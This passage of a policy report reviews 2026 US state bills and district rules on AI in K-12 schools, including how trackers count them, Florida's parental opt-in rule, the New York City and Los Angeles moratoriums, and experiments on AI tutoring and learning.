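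The lists also stop at different dates. A New York senator filed a companion to A 9190 on April 30, three weeks after MultiState published its total, according to LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S10133* (2026). The New York State Assembly's *An act to amend the education law, in relation to human-led instruction* (2026) appeared on July 31. Reports of a bill's status can be out of date too. On April 9, MultiState listed Mississippi's SB 2294 as passed but not yet law, although the governor had signed it the day before, according to BillSponsor's *Mississippi Senate Bill 2294* (2026). ExcelinEd still called it a proposal on May 26.

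### How Bellwether searched for bills

Bellwether describes its method in more detail than the other trackers do. It started with data from LegiScan, a legislative database, on roughly 150,000 state bills. It then narrowed them down in stages:

1. It removed federal legislation and anything that was not a formal bill, such as resolutions.
2. It kept bills with K-12 vocabulary in their title, description or subject tags, which left 25,000 to 30,000.
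3. It kept those that had gone to a committee on education, workforce or a related subject, which left 7,000 to 9,000.
4. It kept those that had passed at least one chamber and had seen some action in 2026, which left 3,000 to 3,200.
5. An AI model read the full text of each bill and judged whether it dealt with school choice, credentials or AI, which left about 570.
6. Bellwether's analysts reviewed these and kept about 390, of which roughly 60 concerned AI.

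Bills with AI terms in the title or description could skip the second and third stages. Legislators often send AI bills to technology committees, and the bills' titles don't always mention schools.

Bellwether also had an AI model recheck bills that had passed a chamber but had been rejected at the second or third stage. The first audit found 112 wrongly excluded bills, most of them AI bills whose titles and descriptions never mentioned K-12 topics. Bellwether put them back and added new search terms. The 112 bills are almost twice the number of AI bills on the final list, although many of them presumably dropped out at later stages. A tracker that relies on keywords, with no review of rejected bills, could easily miss a large share of the relevant ones.

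The software could not read bills that states publish only as scanned images, and it could still miss a bill on "ed tech procurement" that never uses the expected terms. Bellwether's list contains no bills that failed in their first chamber, so it can't show how often a newly filed AI bill becomes law. As a rough baseline, between a third and a little under half of the bills on the list that reached the fourth stage had passed at least one chamber.

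### Are chatbot laws education laws?

ExcelinEd's review of school AI policy includes two laws that apply wherever a child uses a chatbot, not just at school. Oregon's SB 1546 requires chatbot companies to limit features that encourage compulsive use by children, and Washington's HB 2225 requires them to report on harmful behavior.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts 126 chatbot bills in 37 states, up from nearly 100 earlier in the year. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports that states had enacted 14 laws on companion chatbots by July 1. FutureEd's total of 11 laws does not include those 14. Adding them would more than double the total, but they require nothing of schools or districts, so it makes more sense to count them separately. They may still matter more than most school laws to a teenager who talks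 to a chatbot at home.

Whiteboard Advisors (2026) used yet another definition. Around the end of April, it counted three states with new laws on AI in K-12 education: Idaho, Utah and New York. The New York law was the RAISE Act, which regulates companies that develop large AI models. The count left out Mississippi, whose governor had signed SB 2294 three weeks earlier.

Brennen listed California among the states that had enacted no AI law in 2026 as of July 1, the day after Newsom signed California's AB 2148. This is probably because the bill's final text says only that school employees and contractors must be natural persons. AB 2148 is an AI law judged by its purpose, though perhaps not by its wording.

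### The share of bills that passed

FutureEd's list is the only one that counts both bills and laws. Of its 71 bills, 11 became law, or 15%. Dividing those 11 laws by MultiState's 134 bills (8%) or Bellwether's 60 (18%) gives meaningless figures, because MultiState's list includes college and privacy bills that FutureEd would not count even if they passed, and Bellwether had already removed most of the failed bills. Dividing the year's roughly 16 laws by 71 would also be wrong, because several of the later laws fall outside FutureEd's subject.

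Even the 15% figure is rough. California, New Jersey and several other states were still in session on June 10, so more of the 71 bills could pass. The numbers are also small enough that the rate would have been 11% if three fewer bills had passed.

FutureEd keeps a similar list of bills on private school choice. It counted 205 bills in 2026, of which 22 (11%) became law, though it may have updated the two lists at different times. According to MultiState, under 15% of all state bills become law on average, and 12% of the AI bills it tracked became law in 2025. AI education bills therefore seem to pass about as often as other bills.

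### What happened to MultiState's examples

| Bill | Subject | Status in MultiState's April analysis | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho SB 1227 | State framework and district policies | Enacted | In force since July 1 |
| Mississippi SB 2294 | Computer science to graduate | Passed both chambers | Enacted April 8 |
| Georgia SB 179 | Computer science to graduate | Passed both chambers | Enacted May 12 |
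| Oklahoma SB 1734 | Human review and district policies | Passed one chamber | Enacted in May |
| Maryland SB 720 and HB 1057 | State guidance and district policies | Passed one chamber | SB 720 enacted May 26 |
| California AB 1159 | No AI training on student data | Passed one chamber | Enacted September 10 |
| Vermont H 650 | Registration of education technology | Passed one chamber | Registry enacted June 16 in H 211 |
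| Illinois SB 3735 | Opt-outs and student data | Introduced | Back in committee since May 22 |
| New York A 9190 | No classroom AI before ninth grade | Introduced | In committee; lapses at the end of 2026 |
| Arizona HB 4040 | Policies on students' AI use | Introduced | Died when the session ended June 13 |
| New Jersey A 4352 and S 2862 | AI lessons from kindergarten | Introduced | In committee; can carry over into 2027 |

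Six of the 11 proposals (55%) became law, or seven (64%) counting Vermont's registry. Counting by bill number gives six of 13 (46%). These rates are far above 15% because MultiState chose notable bills, most of which were already well advanced. The seven proposals that had passed at least one chamber by April all became law, at least in part, and the other four are still pending or dead. Passing one chamber does not guarantee enactment, however, as Washington's SB 5956 passed the Senate and then stalled in the House.

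Vermont enacted only part of H 650, which would have had the state both register and certify education technology. According to *Data Privacy, Technology and AI*, a review of the session by the Vermont law firm DRM, the Senate dropped certification and added a two-year moratorium on AI chatbots in schools. Legislators then removed the moratorium too and moved the registry into H 211, *An act relating to data brokers and personal information* (Vermont General Assembly, 2026). The governor signed H 211 on June 16, according to IAPP's *Vermont becomes 23rd state to enact consumer privacy law*. Under the registry, companies must tell the secretary of state about their products, their privacy policies and the schools that use them.

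A tracker that follows only H 650 would record a failure. BillSponsor's *Mississippi House Bill 1035* (2026) likewise lists Mississippi's separate computer science bill as dead in committee, although the bill's requirement became law in SB 2294. Enactment rates for individual bills therefore understate how many proposals become law.

### Why most bills fail

Many bills fail without anyone having to explain why. New York's A 9190 went to a committee on January 7 and had not left it by March. Representative Nick Kupper sponsored Arizona's HB 4040 without cosponsors, according to PRIA's *Arizona HB 4040*.

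Illinois's SB 416 had wide support in the Senate but ran out of time in the House. It would have required school boards to approve AI tools and to stop teachers from using AI for grading that calls for professional judgment. It began in January 2025 as a different bill, and Senator Robert Martwick filed the AI text as an amendment only on May 11, 2026. The Senate passed it 57 to 0 on May 21, according to the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy (2025). The House then had ten days until the May 31 deadline. The bill missed that deadline and went back to the House Rules Committee.

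SB 416 replaced Martwick's SB 3735, which had met opposition. SB 3735 would have let families opt out of school-issued devices and online assignments, with the district supplying paper copies. The Illinois Association of School Boards (IASB, 2026) testified that opting out of technology completely would create significant challenges for districts. It also wanted legislators to wait for the state's AI guidance. Senators set SB 3735 aside and moved two of its three parts into narrower bills. They dropped the opt-out and left the third part, on how companies use student data for AI, for another year. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) shows that SB 3735 returned to the Senate's Assignments Committee the day after SB 416 passed.

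Democrats on the House's AI committee voted against another Arizona bill, HB 2409, because it gave the state education department a program to run but no money to run it, News From The States reports. The bill passed the committee on a party-line vote. Many of the bills that did become law also provide no funding, so a lack of money doesn't always stop a bill. It may even help one pass, since a bill that costs the state nothing can avoid the budget committee.

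Vetoes are rarer, but Arizona Governor Katie Hobbs, a Democrat, vetoed Kupper's HB 4005 on June 19, according to BillTrack50's *AZ HB4005* (2026). The bill would have required AI lessons in grades 3, 6, 8, 10 and 12, according to the Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 4005*. The Arizona House of Representatives' *HB4005* (2026) records final votes of 31 to 22 in the House and 16 to 13 in the Senate. Both were the minimum needed to pass, because Arizona requires a majority of all members in each chamber.

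The veto may not mean that Hobbs strongly opposed AI lessons. News From The States' *Katie Hobbs adds 88 vetoes to her record* reports that the Republican legislature had sent her more than 150 bills in its last week, many of them passed along party lines, and that she was vetoing dozens of them. The bill had too little support for the legislature to override the veto.

Federal pressure could also have kept some bills from passing, but Brennen's figures are poor evidence that the threat to broadband money did so, because the pattern depends on one state. Brennen found that 29 states had enacted AI laws of any kind by July 1, compared with 39 a year earlier. The states without a new law had an average of $921 million in federal broadband money, while those with one had $742 million, as might be expected if states with more to lose held back. Brennen calculated that a single new AI law in California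 would reverse the comparison, to $780 million and $874 million. Newsom has since signed one, AB 1159.

### Which party passed the laws

Both Republican-controlled and Democratic-controlled states have enacted these laws. The 14 measures that can be identified by name come from 12 states. Republicans hold the governorship and both chambers in six of them (Alabama, Georgia, Idaho, Mississippi, Oklahoma and Utah), and Democrats do in four (California, Illinois, Maryland and Virginia). Control is divided in North Carolina and Vermont. Brennen found a similar balance for AI laws in general, with 61% of the states under full Republican control and 69% of those under full Democratic control having enacted at least one by July 1.

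But Republicans and Democrats seldom sponsor these laws together. Only 31% of the AI laws enacted in the first half of 2026 had sponsors from both parties, and 7% had primary sponsors from both. Some education bills also have sponsors mostly or entirely from one party. Georgia's SB 179 lists eight Republican sponsors and one Democrat, and all four sponsors of Illinois's SB 3735 were Democrats.

Sponsorship mostly reflects which party controls the chamber, since minority-party bills are less likely to get a hearing. Votes better show how much the parties disagree, and most of the enacted school laws passed easily, in Republican Idaho as well as in Democratic California. The parties differ somewhat in what they pass. All three graduation requirements enacted in 2026 came from Republican states, while the Illinois law on teacher evaluations and the California law on who counts as a school employee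 came from Democratic states with strong teachers' unions.

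## Parental permission, age limits and school restrictions in autumn 2026

Most of the AI education laws enacted in 2026 set conditions on how students use AI in school. Three of the year's bills dealt with whether a child should use it at all and who decides, but none became law. In September, Florida's State Board of Education and the country's two largest school districts adopted restrictions similar to those in the bills without new legislation.

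### Three bills that stalled

New York's A 9190, *An Act to amend the education law* (New York State Assembly, 2025), would keep most AI out of classrooms before ninth grade, though teachers could still use it to plan lessons. The bill's main weakness is its broad definition of AI, which includes any machine-based system that makes decisions based on algorithms. That covers a chatbot, but also a math program that picks the next problem by a simple rule, and arguably a spell checker.

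Legislators kept filing related bills long after A 9190 stalled in committee. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the education law* (2026), dated September 2, deals with humanoid robots and AI avatars in teaching. Both bills lapse at the end of 2026, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in January.

The South Carolina General Assembly's *H. 5253* (2026) would have barred schools from requiring or permitting a student to use AI in lessons or school activities without a parent's written consent, which the parent could withdraw at any time. Schools would have had to send parents a list every year of the AI tools in use, the companies behind them and the data they collect. Parents could have sued for violations. A licensed teacher would also have had to approve any AI-generated teaching material before students saw it, a rule with the same drawback as Oklahoma's review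 requirement. The House sent the bill to its education committee on February 24, the day it was introduced. LegiPlex's *South Carolina 2025-2026 Regular Session All Bills* shows no action after that.

Illinois's SB 3735, by contrast, would have allowed the technology until a family objected. The bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Student Educational Technologies Rights Act* (2026), would have let families opt out of devices, online assignments and predictive analytics, and ask a teacher to review any grade that AI had produced. Schools would have had to give families that opted out a "comparable analog version." A school could easily provide a worksheet on paper, but it is unclear what would count as an analog version of a predictive model.

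Legislators dropped the opt-out after a Senate hearing that lasted more than ten hours, according to IASB. The replacement bill, SB 416, would have moved the choice from parents to school districts, but it ran out of time in the House. The Illinois General Assembly's *Student Educational Technology Rights Act* would have required each district to give its schools a list of approved AI models every year. California, however, has a new law on opting out of school laptops.

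### Which tools need a parent's permission in Florida

On September 16, Florida's State Board of Education voted to require districts and charter schools to add AI to their internet safety policies (Kissel, 2026, *Florida approves statewide AI rules for K-12 schools and colleges*). The rule is similar to South Carolina's bill but covers fewer kinds of software.

The Florida Department of Education's *6A-1.0957 Internet Safety Policy* applies to any "artificial intelligence instructional tool," meaning generative AI software that a school gives students for learning, including tutoring, practice, feedback and assignments. When a district approves such a tool, it must tell parents in plain language what the tool is called, which grades and subjects will use it, how it responds to students, and how to object to its content. If students will use the tool directly, parents must also be able to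 opt their child in. A child whose parent does not opt in must have an alternative without AI that is "substantively comparable in instructional quality and access."

The rule exempts AI that does not interact with students and AI that analyzes, classifies, predicts or detects things from existing data. A teacher can therefore plan lessons with a chatbot without asking parents. A district probably needs no opt-in for an AI-writing detector, software that scans students' messages, or a model that predicts who will drop out, though these can affect a student more than a grammar exercise does. The rule bans undisclosed behavior monitoring, but only by instructional tools. It also does not cover a chatbot that a student opens on a personal account at home, because the school did not supply it.

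Reading software that listens to a child is harder to classify, partly because of the definition's history. According to JD Supra, a publisher of law firms' articles, a Florida bill earlier in the year defined an instructional tool as software that "uses artificial intelligence, including machine learning." The board's version has almost the same wording but adds "generative" before "artificial intelligence." The phrase no longer quite makes sense, because most machine learning is not generative. A district could argue that a reading test isn't covered because it recognizes speech and generates nothing, while a parent could argue that it is covered because the definition includes "machine learning."

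Besides parental permission, the rule requires an extra age-appropriateness review of tools for prekindergarten through fifth grade. Districts must publish a list of approved tools, train teachers, and report to the state how often and for how long students use each tool. Tools must keep records of students' exchanges for at least 30 days so that parents can read them. Vendors may not use student data to train commercial models, a restriction with much the same aim as California's AB 1159.

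Even if a parent wants it, districts may not deploy AI designed to meet a student's social or emotional needs, to simulate friendship, or to use humanlike features to keep a student engaged. The ban is clearly aimed at companion chatbots, but it could also affect ordinary products, such as a reading tutor with a cartoon face that cheers a child on, presumably to keep the child reading.

Districts and charter schools have until July 1, 2027, to adopt and implement their policies, so the rule does not guarantee parents anything in the 2026–27 school year. WFTV's *Florida approves new AI rules for classrooms* (2026) notes that questions remain about how districts will apply the rule.

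### How the Florida board acted without a new law

Florida legislators had tried to write these rules themselves. Their "Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights," SB 482, passed the Senate in the spring but stalled in the House, according to Hoodline's *Florida schools scramble as state orders AI crackdown in classrooms* (2026). Two similarly worded Florida Senate amendments (2026) differed on parental permission. One let parents opt out of an AI tool, while the other had them opt in.

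Florida's education department held a workshop in June on amending the State Board of Education's internet safety rule. The board did not need a new statute because it could amend this existing rule, which dates from August 2023. The Florida State Board of Education's *Approval of Amendment to Rule 6A-1.0957, Internet Safety Policy* (2026) relies on existing statutes, including those on the board's general power to make rules, students' online data, and school districts' duties. Florida's legislature has to ratify an agency's rule only if its expected costs pass a threshold, and News From The States reported before the vote that this one was not expected to need ratification.

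This route is faster than legislation, but the result is less secure. A later board can rewrite the rule, and the legislature can override it. Someone affected by the rule could also argue before an administrative judge that the board exceeded its powers under those statutes. The provisions on student data fit easily under internet safety, but those on instructional quality and emotional support are less closely related to it, so they would be more likely to be challenged.

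### Opt-in and opt-out in a class of 30

The choice between opt-in and opt-out matters most for families who never answer. Suppose a teacher wants a class of 30 to use an AI writing tutor. Parents of 16 students say yes, parents of 4 say no, and parents of 10 never reply.

| | Opt-in | Opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| Students who use the tutor | 16 | 26 |
| Students who need an alternative | 14 | 4 |

The parents' views are the same in both columns, but the ten families that did not reply count as a no under opt-in and a yes under opt-out. Some of them may never have seen the message or may not read the language it was in.

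Ten out of 30 may be optimistic. In a study published in 2020, Peter Bergman, Jessica Lasky-Fink and Todd Rogers offered parents at 12 schools in Washington, DC, text alerts about their children's grades, absences and missing work. Fewer than 1% of parents signed up when they had to do it online, but about 95% stayed enrolled when the schools signed them up automatically and let them opt out. A teacher who sends home a paper form and keeps asking for it will do much better than 1%, and parents may care more about AI than about text alerts. Still, if the default determines the outcome for nearly all parents, the result is a poor measure of what they want.

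Opt-in also creates more work. If a district approves five AI tools for one grade, there are 150 decisions to record for a class of 30. If 14 of those students use an alternative, the teacher has to prepare and run two versions of the lesson, and Florida requires the second to be about as good as the first. Many teachers will decide that the AI tutor isn't worth the extra work. The 16 families who said yes would also lose it, so an opt-in rule would work much like a ban.

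With an opt-out rule, such as the one in Oklahoma's SB 1734, the teacher has only four students to plan for, which is manageable. But an opt-out gives little protection against harms that are hard to undo, such as the spread of a child's data, because the child may have used the tool for weeks before a parent notices. A stricter default makes sense for a chatbot that holds long personal conversations with a student, but less sense for ten minutes of grammar practice. Florida's rule treats the two alike if both use generative AI.

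Districts can reduce the number of parents who don't respond by putting the permission question on the annual registration form and requiring a yes or a no. Far fewer students would then be subject to the default, though this would not help with tools that the district approves after registration, such as in November.

### New York City's moratorium

New York City announced on September 2 that students from its program for two-year-olds through eighth grade may not use software with student-facing generative AI during the 2026–27 school year. The policy affects about 600,000 students, roughly two-thirds of the district, according to Stanford SCALE's *Schools Ban AI For Students While Teachers Get It Free*. It does for one year in the city much of what A 9190 would do permanently statewide. It is also better drafted than the bill because it specifies generative AI and doesn't restrict simpler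 software.

High school students keep some access. New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* says that all of them must complete two 45-minute lessons on AI. They may use AI tools in career courses under a teacher's supervision, and any high school may apply to join one of five pilots. Expected use in the pilots ranges from about 15 minutes a week with Quill, a writing program, to one class period a week in a course from Intel. The policy exempts assistive technology that a student's disability plan requires, and English learners keep other tools they need.

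Staff may still use AI to plan lessons, but not to grade, monitor behavior, or decide placement, promotion or graduation. On these points the city is stricter than Oklahoma, which only bars AI from being the primary basis for a decision.

The policy reversed the district's own plans. In March it had proposed a traffic-light system that rated most student use yellow and left the decision to individual teachers. *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that, after a backlash, Chancellor Kamar Samuels admitted that the draft "missed the mark." The campaigners who had opposed the draft wanted a two-year moratorium for every grade. Martina Meijer, a fourth-grade teacher, told Mills Rodrigo that leaving out high schools was dangerous because teenagers rely on chatbots for emotional support.

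A coalition of parents, students, educators and others is due to recommend a longer-term policy in April 2027, but it may not have much new evidence by then. The city promises only a "limited evaluation plan" for the pilots, and schools volunteer for them, so students in pilot schools may already differ from other students. If more schools apply than the city can take, it could choose among them by lottery and compare results at the schools it chose with results at those it didn't. The moratorium will produce little evidence about younger children, since no pilot includes them.

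### Los Angeles and other districts

Los Angeles Unified went further in the same week, blocking generative AI on district devices for students in every grade. *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (Dale, 2026) reports that the announcement surprised the school board and parents. Until then, students aged 13 and over could use approved tools after taking digital citizenship lessons and reviewing the district's rules, according to K-12 Dive's *LAUSD restricts all students from using AI tools* (2026). The restriction covers an estimated 378,000 students and lasts for the school year, while a committee drafts recommendations for the board.

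The block followed a broader campaign against screens. In April the board had voted 6 to 0, with one recusal, for a screen time policy that would take laptops and tablets away from students in first grade and below, according to the Washington Examiner's *Los Angeles schools take the lead in issuing classroom screen time limits* (2026). Schools Beyond Screens, the parent and teacher group that had pressed for those limits, also celebrated the AI block. EdSource's *Should LAUSD restrict generative AI?* (2026) found mixed reactions among education experts and students.

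Both cities reversed their first ChatGPT bans, a quick response to a new product, within a year. The new bans come after more than three years of classroom use, and organized parents support them, so a quiet reversal is less likely.

Other districts may follow. Before the November election, about half of the candidates for Chicago's school board signed a pledge to seek a three-year moratorium on generative AI in classrooms, according to Stateline's *The country's two largest school districts have restricted AI for students* (2026). Stateline also lists smaller districts in Colorado, Kansas, Minnesota, Texas and Washington that have blocked or limited chatbots. The federal government promotes AI in schools but has not tried to stop districts from restricting it. In August, the US Department of Education wrote that limits on devices were ultimately a local decision, according to K-12 Dive.

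### When AI comes with the search engine

Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, found that the two cities' bans would be technically very difficult to carry out. A district can easily block a chatbot's website, but it is much harder to block AI that companies build into the word processors, browsers and search engines students already use.

In November, Google announced that schools could use its search engine only if they opted in to AI, and the Los Angeles Unified School District said it was reviewing the announcement, according to *How will LAUSD respond to Google's AI mandate?* (Yu, 2026). If Google keeps this requirement, the district must either allow AI again, at least in search, or move students to another search engine.

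In Florida, a search engine that writes its own answers arguably becomes an AI instructional tool when a school gives it to students. Parents would then have to opt their children in before they could use it to search the web, and the district would need a comparable search engine without AI for students who aren't opted in. A large district may be able to negotiate a version with the AI switched off, but a small one probably can't.

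Students can also switch to their own phones and laptops, as most of the blocked teenagers in the Common Sense Media survey did. A block is more likely to work on a seven-year-old, who may have no phone, than on a high school junior.

### Experiments on learning with and without AI

At the press conference on the moratorium, Mayor Zohran Mamdani said he had yet to see a study showing that AI benefits elementary and middle school students, except for research sponsored by companies that stand to profit (NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference* (2026)). He was nearly right, but the Tennessee trial of Khanmigo found small gains in middle school math. There is more evidence on older students, and it is mixed.

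The experiment that critics of classroom AI cite most took place at a high school in Turkey in the fall of 2023. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, who published it in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, assigned classes totaling nearly 1,000 students to one of three ways of practicing math. One group had a plain chatbot based on GPT-4. Another had a tutor based on the same model, which was instructed to give hints rather than answers and used correct solutions supplied by teachers. The third had only textbooks and notes.

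During practice, the students with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than the textbook group, and those with the tutor scored 127% higher. On a later exam without AI, the tutor group scored about the same as the textbook group, and the plain chatbot group scored 17% lower. Many students with the plain chatbot had just asked for the answer. They also didn't realize they had learned less, which is a good reason to doubt surveys that ask students whether AI helps them.

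The trial supports restrictions on general chatbots during practice. It does not show that a well-designed tutor is harmful or that it improves exam results. Four other experiments add evidence. Greg Kestin and colleagues (2025) compared an AI tutor with an active physics class at Harvard. Martín De Simone and colleagues (2025) tested after-school sessions with a chatbot in Nigeria for the World Bank. Google DeepMind and the education company Eedi (2025) ran a tutoring trial in five British secondary schools. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) studied programmers learning an unfamiliar software library in research for Anthropic.

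| Experiment | Participants | AI tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kestin and colleagues | 194 college students | Tutor based on GPT-4 | Learned about twice as much as in class, in less time |
| De Simone and colleagues | First-year senior secondary students | Microsoft Copilot, based on GPT-4 | Scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than students without the sessions |
| Google DeepMind and Eedi | 165 students, mostly 13 to 15 | LearnLM, with human tutors checking its messages | 66% solved the first problem on the next topic, against 61% with human tutors alone |
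| Shen and Tamkin | 52 programmers | Assistant based on GPT-4o | Scored 50% on a quiz, against 67% without AI |

Each of the favorable results needs a caveat. The Nigerian students who used Copilot also got six weeks of extra lessons that the comparison group didn't, so some of the gain probably came from the additional teaching. Harvard students are more motivated than most 12-year-olds. The British trial was small, and the company that makes the model helped run it, which is Mamdani's complaint. But a company's involvement is a reason to read a study closely, not to ignore it, since Anthropic also sells AI and its researchers published an unfavorable result.

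Companies have since replaced all of these models with far more capable ones. GPT-4 got many of the Turkish school's math problems wrong, which a current model would seldom do, so the numbers are a poor guide to what a student would gain from an AI tutor in late 2026. The harm may not shrink as the errors do, because students learned less when the chatbot did the work for them, and a better chatbot can do more of that work.

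None of these experiments included elementary school children, the main focus of New York City's moratorium and Florida's extra review. Lance Izumi of the Pacific Research Institute, a free-market think tank in California, told Wickham (2026), in *AI restrictions spread as K-12 school year begins*, that slowing down makes sense because nobody has done long-term studies of students who learn with AI. This is a reasonable argument for a pause, but a permanent ban would make such research impossible in the schools it covered.

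### What voters, students and Brookings think

In August, Gardenswartz (2026) reported in *Poll* that a growing majority of US voters were concerned about AI's effect on learning, and that people across the political spectrum wanted stricter rules for AI in K-12 classrooms. "Stricter rules" could equally mean a moratorium, Florida's permission slips or Maryland's vetting of software, so legislators cannot tell from this result which of these measures voters want.

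Students also worry about AI but use it anyway. In a RAND survey that Kessler cites, the share of middle school, high school and college students who used AI for homework rose from 48% to 62% between May and December 2025. In the same survey, 67% said that using AI for schoolwork harms critical thinking, though some may have been thinking of other students rather than themselves. A student whose classmates all use AI to finish their homework in ten minutes has a strong reason to use it too. Unlike one family's opt-out, a rule for the whole class can remove that pressure.

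Supporters of restrictions often cite the Brookings Institution's *A New Direction for Students in an AI World*, published in January 2026, and New York City lists it among its resources for families. Its researchers interviewed students, parents, teachers and technology experts, gathered views from 50 countries, and reviewed hundreds of studies. They concluded that the risks of generative AI for children's education currently overshadow its benefits, a conclusion based largely on informed judgment about possible harms rather than measured ones. They wanted schools to teach students about AI and use products designed for learning, and did not recommend keeping AI out of schools. Their position is closer to New York City's policy for high schools than to its policy for younger children.

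### Protection and unequal access

Supporters of age limits argue that young children need to struggle with problems on their own and learn alongside other people. Mamdani compared AI to a stove, which a 16-year-old can use safely but a six-year-old is too young to. The comparison is apt in one respect, since it implies that someone has to teach the child in the meantime. New York City's two required lessons, 90 minutes in all, are little preparation for students who may have had no AI in school before ninth grade.

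School blocks and permission forms also don't affect teenagers' conversations with chatbots at home, so they protect less than they seem to. School restrictions are better suited to protecting the school day, including the practice that students in the Turkish trial skipped.

The main argument against restrictions is that they affect students unequally. A student whose parents pay for a good AI tutor will keep using it at home, while a student who relied on the school's tutor loses it. Opt-in rules have a similar effect within a class, since parents who work nights or read little English are probably less likely to return a form. In a class of 30, the default applies to two students if 28 families reply, but to 15 if only half do.

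How much this matters depends on whether the tool works. If a school's chatbot mostly hands out answers, students without permission to use it may be better off, and the richer student at home is paying to learn less. If the chatbot is a good tutor, the permission rule denies help to the students who have the fewest other ways to get it. Florida's rule requires districts to review the evidence that their tools improve learning, and vendors to disclose any independent studies. But a lack of such studies "may not, by itself, preclude approval," so a Florida parent may have to decide on a tool that nobody has independently tested.
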